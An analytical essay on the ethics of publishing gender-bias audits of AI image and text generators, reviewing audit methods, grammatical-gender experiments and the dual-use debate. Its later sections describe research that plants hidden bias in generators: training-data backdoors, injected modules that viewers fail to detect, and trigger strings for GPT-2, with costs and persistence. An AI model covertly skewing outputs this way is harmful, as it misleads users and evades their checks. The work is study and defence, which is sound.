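# The ethics of publishing gender-bias audits of AI generators: misuse of the findings and the case for disclosure

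## What a gender-bias audit of a generator is, and why publishing one raises a question

An AI generator produces a picture or a passage of text from a written prompt. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" does not specify a man or a woman, so the apparent gender of the person in the picture depends on associations in the generator's training data and on whatever its makers did to adjust them. A gender-bias audit measures how often men and women appear across many outputs and how those shares change with the wording or language of the prompt. The auditors who report these results usually work outside the company that made the generator.

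Developers who want to fix a skew can use findings of this kind. But the findings also list which wordings produce which skews, so someone who wanted to keep women out of a set of pictures could use them to do so. Researchers who publish audits know this, and they usually reply that leaving the effects unexamined would be worse.

### How an audit works

An audit starts with prompts. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, built theirs around 150 occupations and 20 adjectives ("a photo of an ambitious person"). They machine-translated the English prompts into eight other languages and had native speakers correct the translations. The full set, including all variants, had 3,630 prompts.

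The next step is to generate many images from each prompt. An image generator starts each picture from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different person each time, and a single picture can't show a bias. Friedrich and colleagues made 100 images per prompt with each of five generators, more than 1.8 million in all. Even 100 images give only a rough estimate. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of successive generations of image models, used 100 images for each occupation and model, and its result for a single occupation had a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

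The auditors then classify the people in the images by apparent gender. Some use human raters, but most use software. Friedrich and colleagues, for example, used the face classifier FairFace. With a text generator, auditors can count pronouns and gendered names instead.

Last comes the comparison with a reference distribution, meaning the gender shares that the auditors treat as unbiased. Friedrich and colleagues took an equal split as their reference and computed a mean absolute deviation:

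MAD = (1/|X|) Σ |P(x) − 0.5|

Here X is the set of prompts and P(x) is the share of one gender in the images for prompt x. A score of 0 means an even split on every prompt, and 0.5 means that each prompt yields only one gender. The absolute value keeps opposite skews from cancelling out. If all the nurses were women and all the builders men, the total would be even, but the MAD would be 0.5. Chance alone also pushes the score above 0 (to about 0.04 with 100 images per prompt), so Friedrich and colleagues compare their results with a coin-flip baseline.

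Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strike a POSE* that an audit that only counts men and women can't detect bias when a user asks for a woman firefighter and gets one. They found such a bias by comparing images of men and women made from the same job prompt and the same starting noise. The men were doing the work, while the women posed for the camera.

### Biased compared with what

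Suppose women hold a fifth of the jobs in some trade, and a generator shows women in a fifth of its pictures of that trade. The generator is unbiased if an audit compares it with the workforce, but shows women 30 percentage points too rarely if the audit compares it with an equal split. More data can't settle which comparison is right, because that depends on whether the audit should test if the pictures match the world as it is or as pictures ought to show it.

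*Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 38 procedures for measuring gender bias in image generators. In 28 of them, the auditor first predicts the gender of the people shown. Four of those 28 then compare the output with real-world shares of men and women, while most of the others compare men with women directly or measure the distance from an even split. Auditors can also compare the output with the training data. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a case in which a generator exaggerated the imbalance in its training data. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training set but about 10% of the people generated from the prompt "engineer".

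Smith and colleagues complain that authors mostly don't defend these targets. They write that an equal split and a match with labour statistics each presuppose a value claim, and that a generator can produce a 50/50 split while still serving one group badly, as the posing firefighters illustrate. Friedrich and colleagues do defend their target. They accept that no single reference is correct, but argue that equality is a reasonable default for a general-purpose system used worldwide, because no universal real-world share exists. Nizam and Davis (2026), whose experiments in *Who Defines Fairness?* mainly concern skin tone, want people to declare the target openly, since those affected may reasonably disagree about it.

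The same ambiguity affects claims of misuse. A campaign group that rewrites its prompts until half the people shown in that trade are women has removed a bias by one standard and introduced one by the other. Anyone who accuses a user of deliberately skewing a generator's output therefore needs to state the reference they are using, as an auditor does.

### What a two-way classifier leaves out

A person who does not exist has no gender identity, so the classifier sorts generated pictures of people by appearance, normally into "male" and "female". *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that its own classifier misses non-binary, non-conforming and androgynous presentations. Adding a third label does not help much. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) gave its labelling model the option "nonbinary", and the model applied it to 332 of 5,675,715 detected people.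 The count does not show whether generators almost never depict such people or the model almost never uses the label. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a study of people in a large collection of web images, also cautions that visual cues are generally a poor guide to whether someone is non-binary.

An audit's published figures can also leave out ambiguous images. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) had three vision-language models label each image "male", "female" or "neither". They recorded an image as "neither" if no two models agreed, and the published shares cover only the images classified as male or female.

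Errors between the two main labels matter too, because they tend to run in one direction. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, compared the detectors that auditors rely on and found that every one was more accurate for men than for women. Face++, a commercial tool, was 98% accurate for men and 77% for women. If each mistake lands in the opposite category, that tool would label an evenly split set of images as roughly 61% male. An auditor who skipped the validation step could report that eleven-point error as bias in the generator.

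The measurements still have value. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that software has no business assigning gender, because such labels restrict people's ability to determine their own. But they also argue that the resulting totals can validly show disparities between men and women, because discrimination against women often works through perceived gender. The totals cannot capture harms to transgender and non-binary people, and Dong and Wang would permit the method only where no reasonable alternative gives the same benefit. Claims about the benefits of audits therefore need the same restriction.

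### Grammatical gender and the generic masculine

Many languages sort their nouns into classes called genders. In German a train is masculine (*der Zug*) and a pair of glasses is feminine (*die Brille*), with no implication about either object. But when a noun refers to a person, its gender often matches the person's. The English word "doctor" can refer to anyone, while German has *Doktorin*, which refers only to a woman, and *Doktor*, which refers to a man or, by a convention known as the generic masculine, to a doctor whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. Some writers use *Doktor\*in*, with a "gender star", to include everybody. A translator of "a photo of a doctor" has to pick one of these, and none matches the English exactly.

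Friedrich and colleagues prompted one generator with the English "doctor" and then the German *Doktor*, using the same starting noise. The two images were nearly identical except for the person's apparent gender.

*Doktor* can mean specifically a male doctor, so it is hard to tell how much of such an effect comes from grammar and how much from meaning. Saeed and colleagues therefore excluded pairs like *Doktor* and *Doktorin* and looked for nouns whose grammatical gender is fixed and contradicts the stereotype, such as the French *une sentinelle* (a guard), which stays feminine when the guard is a man. They tested 200 such nouns from five languages on three commercial generators and found that masculine nouns strongly raised the share of men, while feminine nouns had a weaker and less regular effect.

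### The defence of publishing

In a short ethics statement accompanying these findings, Saeed and colleagues say they examine gender stereotypes without endorsing them. They do not advocate using the effects to manipulate representation "without transparency", and they want developers and users to understand what their choice of language does. They concede that someone could use the research to introduce gender bias on purpose, but argue that "the greater ethical risk comes from ignoring these linguistic effects", because bias in widely deployed multilingual systems would then go unexamined. They have released their methods and data, citing transparency and reproducibility.

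The statement contains no evidence for its central comparison, which is normal for the genre. The judgement may well be right, but it depends on several empirical claims.

The case for disclosure depends on the findings adding little to a would-be manipulator's existing ability to do harm. There are good reasons to think they add little. Anyone can already type "a male doctor", and the experiment is cheap to repeat. Saeed and colleagues paid between four and eight cents an image, so a person curious about two German nouns could generate a hundred pictures of each for under twenty dollars. But an audit might help a manipulator hide their intent. Anyone who reads the prompt "a male doctor" can see what its author wanted, whereas *Doktor* is ordinary German. A published list of innocent-looking wordings that shift the output could help someone who expects others to check the prompts.

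The comparison also assumes that nobody else would look for the bias if the authors kept quiet. If the companies already run such tests in-house, or another group would publish the same result six months later, silence does less harm than the statement implies. Publishing would also do less harm, because a manipulator would get the information anyway.

Publishing an audit does not by itself correct the bias it finds. Saeed and colleagues hope to advance "more equitable multilingual AI development" by revealing sources of bias, but somebody who controls the generator has to read the audit, care about it and make a change that works. If that seldom happens, publication usually leaves the bias in place and adds a description of how to produce it.

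Releasing the data is a separate decision from publishing the paper. Prompts and code let other researchers check the result and test newer generators, but they also save work for anyone who wants to misuse them. The case for releasing them depends on other researchers using them.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

Researchers usually discuss the worry about misuse under the term "dual use", which has at least two meanings in work on language technology. Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, applied it to unintended consequences of research that harm people's lives. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, surveyed researchers in the field and then proposed a narrower definition, the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent. They expressly exclude unintended harms, and give the gender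 disparities that machine translation produces as an example.

Kaffee and colleagues object that the older definition leaves malicious reuse out of scope. Its wording supports them, though Hovy and Spruit's examples include censors adopting text classifiers and people using language technology to generate fake reviews. In practice, the broad version covers both kinds of harm. Van Miltenburg (2025) chose it for a survey of text-generation researchers in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, and the resulting list of issues ranges from disinformation to the water use of data centres.

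Under the narrow definition of dual use, a generator that turns "doctor" into a man nine times out of ten is biased, but no dual use has occurred. Dual use occurs when, for example, a recruiter looks up an audit to find job titles that will keep women out of an advertisement, and then uses them. The narrow definition suits the question of publication better because Saeed and colleagues weigh deliberate exploitation against unexamined bias, and the broad definition would call both dual use.

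The definition is still hard to apply in some cases. Kaffee and colleagues exclude what they call sanction, harm that those in power regard as justified, so on a literal reading it might not cover a ministry that skewed the pictures in schoolbooks under its own regulations. The definition also depends on intent, which is hard to see from outside. An advertising team that tries several wordings and keeps the one that sells best may end up with the same all-male pictures as the recruiter, without anyone having thought about gender.

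## Controlled experiments: how far the language of a prompt shifts gender

Saeed and colleagues tested nouns whose grammatical gender contradicts the stereotype, such as the feminine German noun *die Wache* (a guard). If a generator draws more women for *die Wache* than for the English "guard", the stereotype can't explain the difference.

The researchers began with a few nouns of their own and asked four language models for more. They used dictionaries to check that each noun had a fixed grammatical gender, and kept it if at least three of five annotators thought its stereotype conflicted with that gender. The final list has 40 nouns in each of French, Spanish, Italian, German and Russian. Of the 200, 111 are feminine, mostly words for jobs and positions of power. Many of the 89 masculine nouns are words for kinds of women, such as *der Backfisch* (a teenage girl), or for things that the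 annotators associated with women, such as gossip and perfume.

For their benchmark, GRAMVIS, Saeed and colleagues put each noun into four templates like "A photo of the face of a single guard engaged at work". They ran every prompt in the noun's own language and, as controls, in English and Chinese, where nouns have no grammatical gender. Three generators (DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux Pro 1.1) made four images per prompt, 28,800 in total.

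### The size of the shift

For the masculine nouns, men made up about 23% of the images from English prompts and 74% of those from prompts in the original language. (The paper's abstract gives 22% and 73%.) The increase was statistically significant in all 15 combinations of language and generator.

Feminine nouns had a much smaller effect, raising the share of women in the images by 3 points, from about 35% in English to 38% in the original languages. The English figure is the average of the 15 for feminine nouns in the main results table, and the body of the paper also reports a 3-point effect. The abstract instead gives 28% for English, which would make the gain ten points. That figure may come from averaging the English and Chinese baselines together, which gives about 27%.

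Even the 3 points are an average of effects in opposite directions. Saeed and colleagues report that seven of the 15 comparisons with English were significant for feminine nouns, but three of those seven were falls in the share of women. The largest fall was for DALL-E 3 in German, from 53% women with English prompts to 25% with German ones. Averaging the published effects over the five languages shows how much depends on the generator and on the control:

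| Generator | Masculine nouns: change in share of men, against English | Against Chinese | Feminine nouns: change in share of women, against English | Against Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Pro 1.1 | +68 | +62 | +13 | +12 |
| Ideogram v3 | +54 | +48 | +10 | +25 |
| DALL-E 3 | +31 | +15 | −14 | +16 |

(Percentage points, computed from the results of Saeed and colleagues.)

With feminine nouns, the share of women in DALL-E 3's images was 14 points lower than with the English translations but 16 points higher than with the Chinese ones. The images from the gendered languages are the same in both comparisons, but DALL-E 3 drew women about half the time for the English translations and about a fifth of the time for the Chinese ones. Saeed and colleagues suspect that developers have corrected gender stereotypes mainly in English, though they say they can't prove it from their data. If they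 are right, switching from English to German changes DALL-E 3's images mostly because the correction is lost, rather than because of the noun's grammar.

DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts before drawing anything and, as Klassert, Ulges and Fu note in *BAFIS* (2026), translates German prompts into English as it does so. The image generator may therefore never receive the German noun, in which case the result would depend on how the rewriting step translated it.

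Saeed and colleagues also argue that the effect is stronger in languages with more training data. The masculine shift averages about 56 points in French, Spanish and German, compared with 44 in Italian and Russian. But two languages are weak evidence for a trend, and with Flux the shift was larger in Italian than in French or German.

Ambiguous images don't seem to explain any of these results. The classifiers labelled 5.1% of the images from prompts in gendered languages "neither", compared with 0.4% from English, but the main pattern held when Saeed and colleagues added those images back to the totals.

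### What in the prompt causes it

In the gendered languages, the templates that Saeed and colleagues describe as neutral signal gender along with the noun, because some of their words have to agree with it. The French template has *une seule sentinelle engagée au travail* for a feminine noun, but *un seul* and *engagé* for a masculine one. One German template refers to the person's task as *ihre Aufgabe* after a feminine noun and *seine Aufgabe* after a masculine one, and *seine* is also the ordinary German word for "his".

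Agreement is part of how grammatical gender works, so this does not invalidate the comparison between languages. But it leaves open whether the effect comes from the nouns or from the articles, participles and possessives. If *seine* causes most of it, a user who writes a short prompt with the same noun and no possessive might barely shift the output.

The feminine prompts also contain masculine words. The French one ends *représentée par un humain*, and the Spanish, Italian, German and Russian versions also use a masculine noun for "human". Feminine prompts therefore give mixed gender signals while masculine prompts are consistent, which could explain some of the difference in strength between the two effects. One of the four French templates marks gender only on the article, so comparing it with the others would show how much the extra markers add, but the published tables combine all four.

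The word list also has problems. Saeed and colleagues gloss several of the masculine nouns with the word "woman" or "female", including *succube* (a female demon), *laideron* (an ugly woman) and *Vamp* (a seductive woman). English prompts containing those words will produce women, which lowers the share of men in the control for reasons unrelated to grammar. A few entries also break the study's own rules. *Starlette* and *grisette* are feminine nouns in French, but the list has them as *un starlette* and *un grisette*. The Spanish *boxeadora* has a masculine counterpart, *boxeador*.

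A bigger worry is that some of the nouns are obscure. *Backfisch* literally means a fish for frying, and the French *bas-bleu* (an intellectual woman) literally means a blue stocking. A generator that hasn't learned the idiom may draw its default person, often a man, while the English and Chinese translations are explicit. The share of men would then rise even if grammatical gender had no effect.

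Much of the headline effect could come from the generators losing the stereotype along with the noun's meaning. The averages fit this explanation well. With English prompts, men made up 23% of the images for the masculine nouns and 65% for the feminine ones, as the stereotypes predict. In the gendered languages, the figures were 74% and 62%.

Failure to understand the nouns can't explain the whole effect, because it should produce about the same share of men for both groups. With Flux in French, men made up 80% of the images for masculine nouns and 47% for feminine nouns, and the gaps in German (86% and 56%) and Spanish (85% and 61%) were also wide. Those gaps run in the direction of the grammar and against the stereotype. In Italian, however, Flux produced 86% and 89%, as expected if grammar had no effect. So grammar probably shifts gender representation for some generators in some languages,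 but by less than 51 points. Comparing near-synonyms with opposite grammatical genders in the same language would give a better estimate.

Saeed and colleagues anticipated a related objection, that their masculine and feminine nouns cover different topics. They repeated the analysis within each topic and found, for example, that Flux went from no men to 94% men for masculine Spanish occupation words. But only about 15 of the masculine nouns are occupations, or roughly three per language, so a couple of odd words could produce a result like that.

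The language of a prompt can also change a picture in ways that have nothing to do with gender. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, prompted seven generators for people of 171 cultural identities in 14 languages. They wanted to know whether, say, a Finnish prompt for "a German person" gives a picture that resembles other pictures of Germans or other pictures from Finnish prompts. To measure this they converted each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images get similar lists, and computed a "surface-over-semantics" score:

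SoS = cos(s, e) − cos(l, e)

Here e is the embedding of the image, s is the average embedding of all images of that cultural identity, l is the average for all images from prompts in that language, and cos measures how similar two embeddings are. A negative score means that the language of the prompt had more influence than the identity specified in it.

Six of the seven generators had a negative average. The exception was AltDiffusion, a multilingual generator, but even its images followed the prompt language in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which were not part of its training. The effects could be crude. More than 68% of the images that Stable Diffusion made from Finnish prompts contained trees.

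Finnish has no grammatical gender, and neither does Chinese, which also had strong effects in some generators. A comparison between German and English prompts therefore mixes the effect of grammar with everything else a generator associates with German. Holtermann and colleagues mainly measured culture, so their scores can't be subtracted from the shifts in gender. But the scores are a reason to prefer comparisons within one language, like the one between masculine and feminine French nouns.

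### Ordinary occupations in nine languages

Friedrich and colleagues used everyday job titles, without selecting for a conflict between grammar and stereotype. Their benchmark, MAGBIG, covers nine languages, and they ran it on five openly available generators (MultiFusion, AltDiffusion, MuLan, CogView4 and Lumina 2). The output was skewed in every language, including Korean and Chinese, which have no grammatical gender. The researchers found no clear link between how a language marks gender and the size of the skew. With MultiFusion, switching from French to Spanish increased the skew substantially, although both languages have gendered nouns.

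This need not contradict the 51-point shift, because the two studies measure different things. Friedrich and colleagues report the mean absolute deviation (MAD), which ignores the direction of a skew. A prompt scores |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.4 if 90 of its 100 images show men, and also 0.4 if only 10 do.

Suppose a generator given English prompts draws men in 80% of its pictures of engineers and 20% of its pictures of nurses. Both jobs score 0.3, so the MAD is 0.3. Now suppose German masculine job titles raise the share of men by 20 percentage points in each job. Engineers go to 100% men and score 0.5, and nurses go to 40% and score 0.1. The MAD is still 0.3, even though the grammar changed the gender shown in a fifth of the pictures.

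Something like this seems to have happened in the study by Klassert and colleagues. They took English and German prompts from MAGBIG, added prompts for groups of people, and had each of five generators make four images for each of 1,057 prompts, 21,140 images in total. When the prompt was a plain job title, about 70% of Playground v2.5's images showed men in English and over 80% in German. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium also passed 80% in German. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in MAD between the two languages.

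They also report that German output was *less* skewed than English output in most job categories when all types of prompt were pooled. In construction and maintenance, for instance, men made up 86% of the people generated from English prompts and 70% of those from German ones. The pooled German prompts seem to include feminine job titles or gender-star forms, which have no English counterpart and are more or less direct requests for women, so the difference probably isn't an effect of the German language itself.

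The size of the shift also depends on the nouns chosen. If a generator already draws nearly every engineer as a man, a masculine noun can hardly raise the share of men. Saeed and colleagues picked masculine nouns with feminine associations, which leave the most room for an increase. On the same masculine nouns, DALL-E 3 shifted less than half as much as Flux, so there's no reason to expect five other generators to match either one.

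The chance baseline that Friedrich and colleagues plot is higher than the 0.04 that a fair coin would give at 100 images per prompt. They simulated it with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives about 0.08 and would be right for 25 images per prompt. Their finding of bias still holds, because the generators exceeded even this higher baseline.

Klassert and colleagues used the same baseline with only four images per prompt, so the mismatch could change their conclusion. In four tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads differs from one half by almost 0.19 on average. DALL-E 3 had the lowest score in their study, 0.195. They conclude that no generator reached the random baseline, but if they scored each prompt separately, DALL-E 3's score is about what chance would produce with four images.

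A low MAD doesn't necessarily mean that a generator is fair, either. When Friedrich and colleagues prompted generators in languages outside their training data, the scores fell close to the baseline because the pictures had little to do with the prompt. In some of these languages, it took thousands of attempts to get 100 images with a visible face.

### Neutral wording as a remedy

Audits of wording would be more useful to the public if readers could fix gender skew by rewording their prompts. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by replacing job titles with descriptions, so that "an accountant" became "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". On average the skew fell substantially but stayed well above the baseline. The reduction varied a lot between generators and languages, and for MultiFusion in English and Spanish it was too small to be statistically significant.

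The longer, reworded prompts produced fewer close-up portraits and more scenes of people at work, and MultiFusion needed a median of 122 attempts instead of 109 to produce 100 images with a visible face. This would be a drawback for someone who needs a headshot, though it may not matter for an illustration.

The descriptions are grammatically gendered too. Friedrich and colleagues point out that the word for "person" is feminine in the gendered languages they tested, as in the German *eine Person*. Some of the improvement in those languages might come from feminine grammar offsetting a male default, which would make it a little misleading to call the wording neutral.

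The German gender star has a similar problem. Friedrich and colleagues found that a generator splits *Jurist\*in* (lawyer) into a masculine stem, a star and a feminine ending, which together are the feminine *Juristin* with a star in the middle. In their examples, the star form often changed the person shown from a man to a woman, but seldom the reverse. It slightly lowered the MAD overall because most German job titles already produced too many men. For a job that a generator already draws mostly as women, the star would probably make the imbalance worse.

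Friedrich and colleagues had much better results with Fair Diffusion, a method that steers the image during generation instead of relying on the prompt. The skew can therefore be corrected, but mainly by people who control how the generator runs. A user who reads the audit and rewords a prompt can only partly reduce it.

### Newer generators

Saeed and colleagues ran their tests in April 2025 and warn that later versions of the generators may behave differently. Image generators have changed a good deal since then, and the more recent audits don't suggest that bias falls steadily with each release.

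*Newer Is Not Fairer* compares four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. The share of men was 77% for versions 1.5 and 2.1, rose to 81% for SDXL and fell to 70% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But the newest version drew pilots as men 98% of the time, up from 80–88% in the earlier ones.

The same study tried five English wordings for each occupation, from "a headshot of a" to "a person working as a", and measured how much the share of men varied between them. The standard deviation rose from 9.6 percentage points in the oldest version to 13.3 in the newest, but this is thin evidence that newer generators are more sensitive to wording, because each wording had only 20 images per occupation. With so few images, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about nine points for an occupation that a generator draws as 80% men. Using the same 20 random seeds for every wording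 may have reduced this noise somewhat, but chance could still account for a good part of the measured variation.

The best recent evidence on commercial products comes from *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026), which tested the January 2026 versions of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. Each generator made 400 images from each of four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic". Most of Gemini's images showed women and most of GPT Image's showed men, so an audit of one product is weak evidence about the other.

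Balestri and *Newer Is Not Fairer* used only English prompts and did not test grammatical gender, so it is not known how these newer products respond to *die Wache*. Anyone hoping to exploit the 2025 results would first have to repeat at least part of the experiment to find out whether the effect still exists in the generator they use.

### Where a shift would matter

Readers can't judge the harm of a 20- or 50-point shift without knowing what the pictures are for, so Luna and colleagues base their approach to auditing on how a generator is used. They take risk tiers from the EU's AI Act and describe three uses of the same generator: forensic images for the police (high risk), public communication in media and health (limited risk), and educational or creative images (minimal risk). For each use, the auditor lists plausible harms and then picks measurements that could detect them. They treat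 the harms as hypotheses and don't infer them from a skewed score alone.

Suppose a German police officer types *der Täter* (the culprit) into an image generator because it is the usual word, although the witness couldn't tell whether the person was a man or a woman. If the generator responds to the masculine noun with a picture of a man, the police might look for the wrong people. The same skew in a fantasy illustration would do little harm. For the police case, Luna and colleagues would want several kinds of evidence, including whether the generator follows instructions equally well for men and women. Saeed and colleagues mainly provide one kind, counts of apparent gender, as do Friedrich and colleagues.

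The tiers are less convincing for deliberate misuse. Educational images are in the lowest tier because of how they are ordinarily used, but someone skewing images on purpose would care more about the size of the audience. A publisher who kept women out of a science textbook would reach every child in the schools that bought it.

### Asking for a gender outright

Someone who wants skewed pictures can specify the gender in the prompt, without relying on any of these grammatical effects. Friedrich and colleagues also tested explicitly feminine job titles, such as the German *Buchhalterin* (a female accountant), in the five languages with gendered nouns. The generators produced almost only female-looking faces, even for jobs that they otherwise drew as men, so a single word could override the default skew seen with ordinary prompts.

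Grammatical gender has a much weaker effect. With feminine nouns, Saeed and colleagues got at most 53% women, using Flux in French. Masculine nouns worked better, but about 18% of the people pictured were still women even with Flux, the most responsive generator. An explicit request for men would presumably work as well as one for women, but there is less evidence for this because Friedrich and colleagues ran no full set of explicitly male prompts and show only sample images for "male nurse".

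The main remaining advantage of using grammar is therefore concealment, since an ordinary job title like *Buchhalter* doesn't reveal the user's intent. But grammar adds fairly little when the model already favours men by default. Klassert and colleagues found that switching from English to German job titles raised the share of men in Playground v2.5's images from about 70% to a little over 80%.

An English prompt can also favor one gender without naming it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), an audit of six open generators, found that adding "corporate" to a portrait prompt led to more men and adding "beautiful" led to more women. Most people could guess both effects without an audit, and could also guess that masculine job titles lead to more men. Most of the nouns in GRAMVIS would not help an employer disguise a request for one gender, because they are words, such as "succubus", that an employer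 would have no reason to use in a prompt.

A manipulator would find it harder to guess which generators respond to the words added to a prompt. In *Beyond the Prompt*, these words hardly affected Qwen-Image but strongly affected FLUX.1-dev and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Publishing such a comparison saves the manipulator some trial and error, and it gives the developers of the more sensitive generators the same information.

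## Experiments that make generators biased on purpose

Rewording a prompt can only draw on tendencies that the generator already has. But several research groups have built techniques that impose a chosen bias on a generator, some to correct its output and others to show how an attacker could distort it.

### Reducing, amplifying and reversing bias with one method

Sheng, Chang and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on the text generator GPT-2 in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020). They searched for strings of text that, when placed before a prompt, change how GPT-2 writes about a group of people. They measured "regard", meaning whether a sentence makes readers think better or worse of the person it describes. Regard differs from gender representation, since a text can mention men and women equally often and still portray the women worse.

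A program finds the string by repeatedly improving it towards a goal that the researchers set. To create a bias, they reward negative text about one group and positive text about the other. Swapping the groups reverses the bias. To reduce bias, they use the same method but reward neutral and positive text about both groups.

By default, GPT-2 portrayed Black people more negatively than White people. Sheng and colleagues could widen, reverse or narrow that gap, and do the same for gender and sexual orientation, though the effect varied a lot in strength between groups. The bias-reducing version also worked on a chatbot, DialoGPT. On a scale from −1 to 1, its replies had an average regard of 0.31 for people with female names and 0.35 for people with male names. Adding the string raised both averages to 0.57.

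The search needs access to the model's internals and took one to two hours on a single graphics card. The resulting strings are gibberish, so a user who saw one in a prompt would probably wonder about it. But a chatbot's operator can add the string where users can't see it, and the model's output is still grammatical.

Sheng and colleagues released their code and do not discuss misuse. They treat induced bias as a diagnostic tool, because the ease of turning a model against a group is evidence of the model's vulnerability. Their search relied on about 300 labelled sentences from a 2019 study of bias in text generators, which Sheng also led. Data from an audit therefore contributed to a technique for creating bias, although labelling 300 new sentences would take little work.

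### Tampering with an image generator

Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs activate, in versions of Stable Diffusion. The tampered generator mostly behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular pair of ordinary words, and then it adds a feature that the user didn't ask for. To plant the backdoor, an attacker has to get altered examples into the training data. The attacker could be an employee, the company itself, someone who shares a modified model online, or someone who posts the examples on websites and waits for a developer to collect them.

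In the one gender case, the planted feature was showing professors as women. With varied prompts that contained both words, women made up 8.6% of the images from the untampered generator and 68.5% of those from the tampered one. This eightfold rise is the top of the four- to eightfold range given in the paper's abstract. Four of the other five planted features became 3.7 to 6.9 times as common. The fifth, old age, became only 1.6 times as common, partly because it already appeared in 44% of the untampered generator's images.

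Measured against an equal split, the gender attack made the generator less biased. The share of women went from 41 percentage points below half to 18.5 points above it. Naseh and colleagues write in their ethics statement that the same methods could produce more representative images of key professions. But whether an attack raises or lowers the bias, someone else has chosen the gender of the people in the user's pictures and hidden that choice.

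Naseh and colleagues put the cost of biasing a generator at $12.80 to $17.80. This covers what commercial AI services charge for the altered images and their accompanying text. It excludes the unaltered images the researchers also used and the computing time for training, so the full cost would be higher, though probably still small for a company or a political campaign.

The planted bias was hard to remove. Naseh and colleagues tested two cases, neither about gender. In both, further training on as many as 50,000 clean examples made biased outputs less common, but still more common than from an untampered generator.

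It is less clear how many users would notice. Naseh and colleagues argue that people check whether a picture contains what they asked for and overlook the rest. They base this on a score for how well the images match the prompts, which hardly changed, rather than on a test with users. They also reason that an attacker would keep the rate well below 100%, since a feature that appears every time attracts attention. They leave the question of whether such pictures change anyone's beliefs to future research.

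### Changes that viewers overlook

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, did test what people notice. They insert a small module between the part of the generator that reads the prompt and the part that draws the picture, and it nudges every prompt in a chosen direction. Anyone who runs or distributes a generator could add the module without retraining the generator. (Huang and colleagues call the retraining in the backdoor attack expensive, and it is one of the costs Naseh and colleagues leave out of their estimate.) In one of their scenarios, a company sends gloomier pictures to users in developing countries than to users in developed ones.

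Their main experiments were about mood. They used a vision-language model to judge whether the second image in a pair was more negative than the first. The model rated the second image more negative in 14.4% of pairs when neither image had been altered, and in 80.2% when the second came from the altered generator. The effect was weaker for SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion with a strong tendency to make cheerful pictures. Its rate for images of people reached only 35.1%.

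Huang and colleagues then showed pairs of images to 24 people and asked which one was more likely to contain an implanted bias. The participants picked the altered image 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7%, and otherwise said they weren't sure. They noticed the change in mood, but it didn't make them suspect tampering. When asked which image looked more negative, they chose the altered one 67.3% of the time and the original 8.9%.

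This result doesn't carry over directly to gender, which appears in the paper only as an illustration. Viewers can usually see whether a person in a picture looks like a man or a woman, and Huang and colleagues class gender among the explicit biases that are easier to detect. But a skew in gender representation is still hard to see, because no single picture reveals it.

Two existing methods for removing bias barely affected the attack, leaving the rate of negative images at 78.2% and 79.6%. Huang and colleagues published their code, and their paper has no ethics statement.

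### Finding a planted bias

Later work suggests that defenders can do better than this, at least under test conditions. In *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) used Naseh and colleagues' method to plant 17 biases in Stable Diffusion, then tried to find and remove them. Their system uses a vision-language model to identify features that appear too often in several images from a suspicious prompt, then retrains the generator to avoid those features. It detected the group of biases that includes gender, race and age with 98.7% accuracy, compared with 46.6% for OpenBias, an earlier detector designed for naturally occurring bias.

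The test was easier than finding bias in an unfamiliar generator. Cai and colleagues selected the test images by hand so that they contained only the planted bias. Somebody who downloads a generator has to work out which prompts to try, and Naseh and colleagues argue that nobody could try every combination of words.

The removal results are also hard to interpret for gender. Depending on which of three models judged the images, the planted gender appeared in 85% to 91% of them before treatment and in 8% to 10% afterwards. Cai and colleagues count this as success because a lower rate is better on their measure. That makes sense for a planted moustache, but a generator that shows one gender in only 8% of its images presumably shows the other in most of the rest, which is at least as far from an equal split as before.

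*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) describes a general backdoor detector for someone who can inspect the whole model but knows nothing about the attack, and *BlackMirror* (2026) proposes one that works without access to the model's internals. Detectors that examine one prompt or one picture at a time may miss a gender bias, because a picture of a woman is a good response to the prompt "a professor". To detect a shift in the share of women, a defender needs many images and some idea of what share to expect.

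The backdoor for professors also affected prompts that named the occupation without the second word, raising the share of women from 14.7% to 59.7%. An ordinary audit of occupations would have caught this if someone had published figures for the untampered generator. The spillover was smaller for the other five planted features, and a more careful attacker might avoid most of it.

### Fair Diffusion: a correction tool that works both ways

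Fair Diffusion, the tool that reduced gender skew so well in the MAGBIG experiments, comes from a team that overlaps with MAGBIG's. In *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024) designed it to let users choose the gender shares they want. For each picture, the tool picks a gender at random, with odds set by the user, and steers the picture towards a woman and away from a man, or the other way round. This needs no retraining, but the user must be able to run the generator with the tool attached, which customers of a closed commercial service usually can't do.

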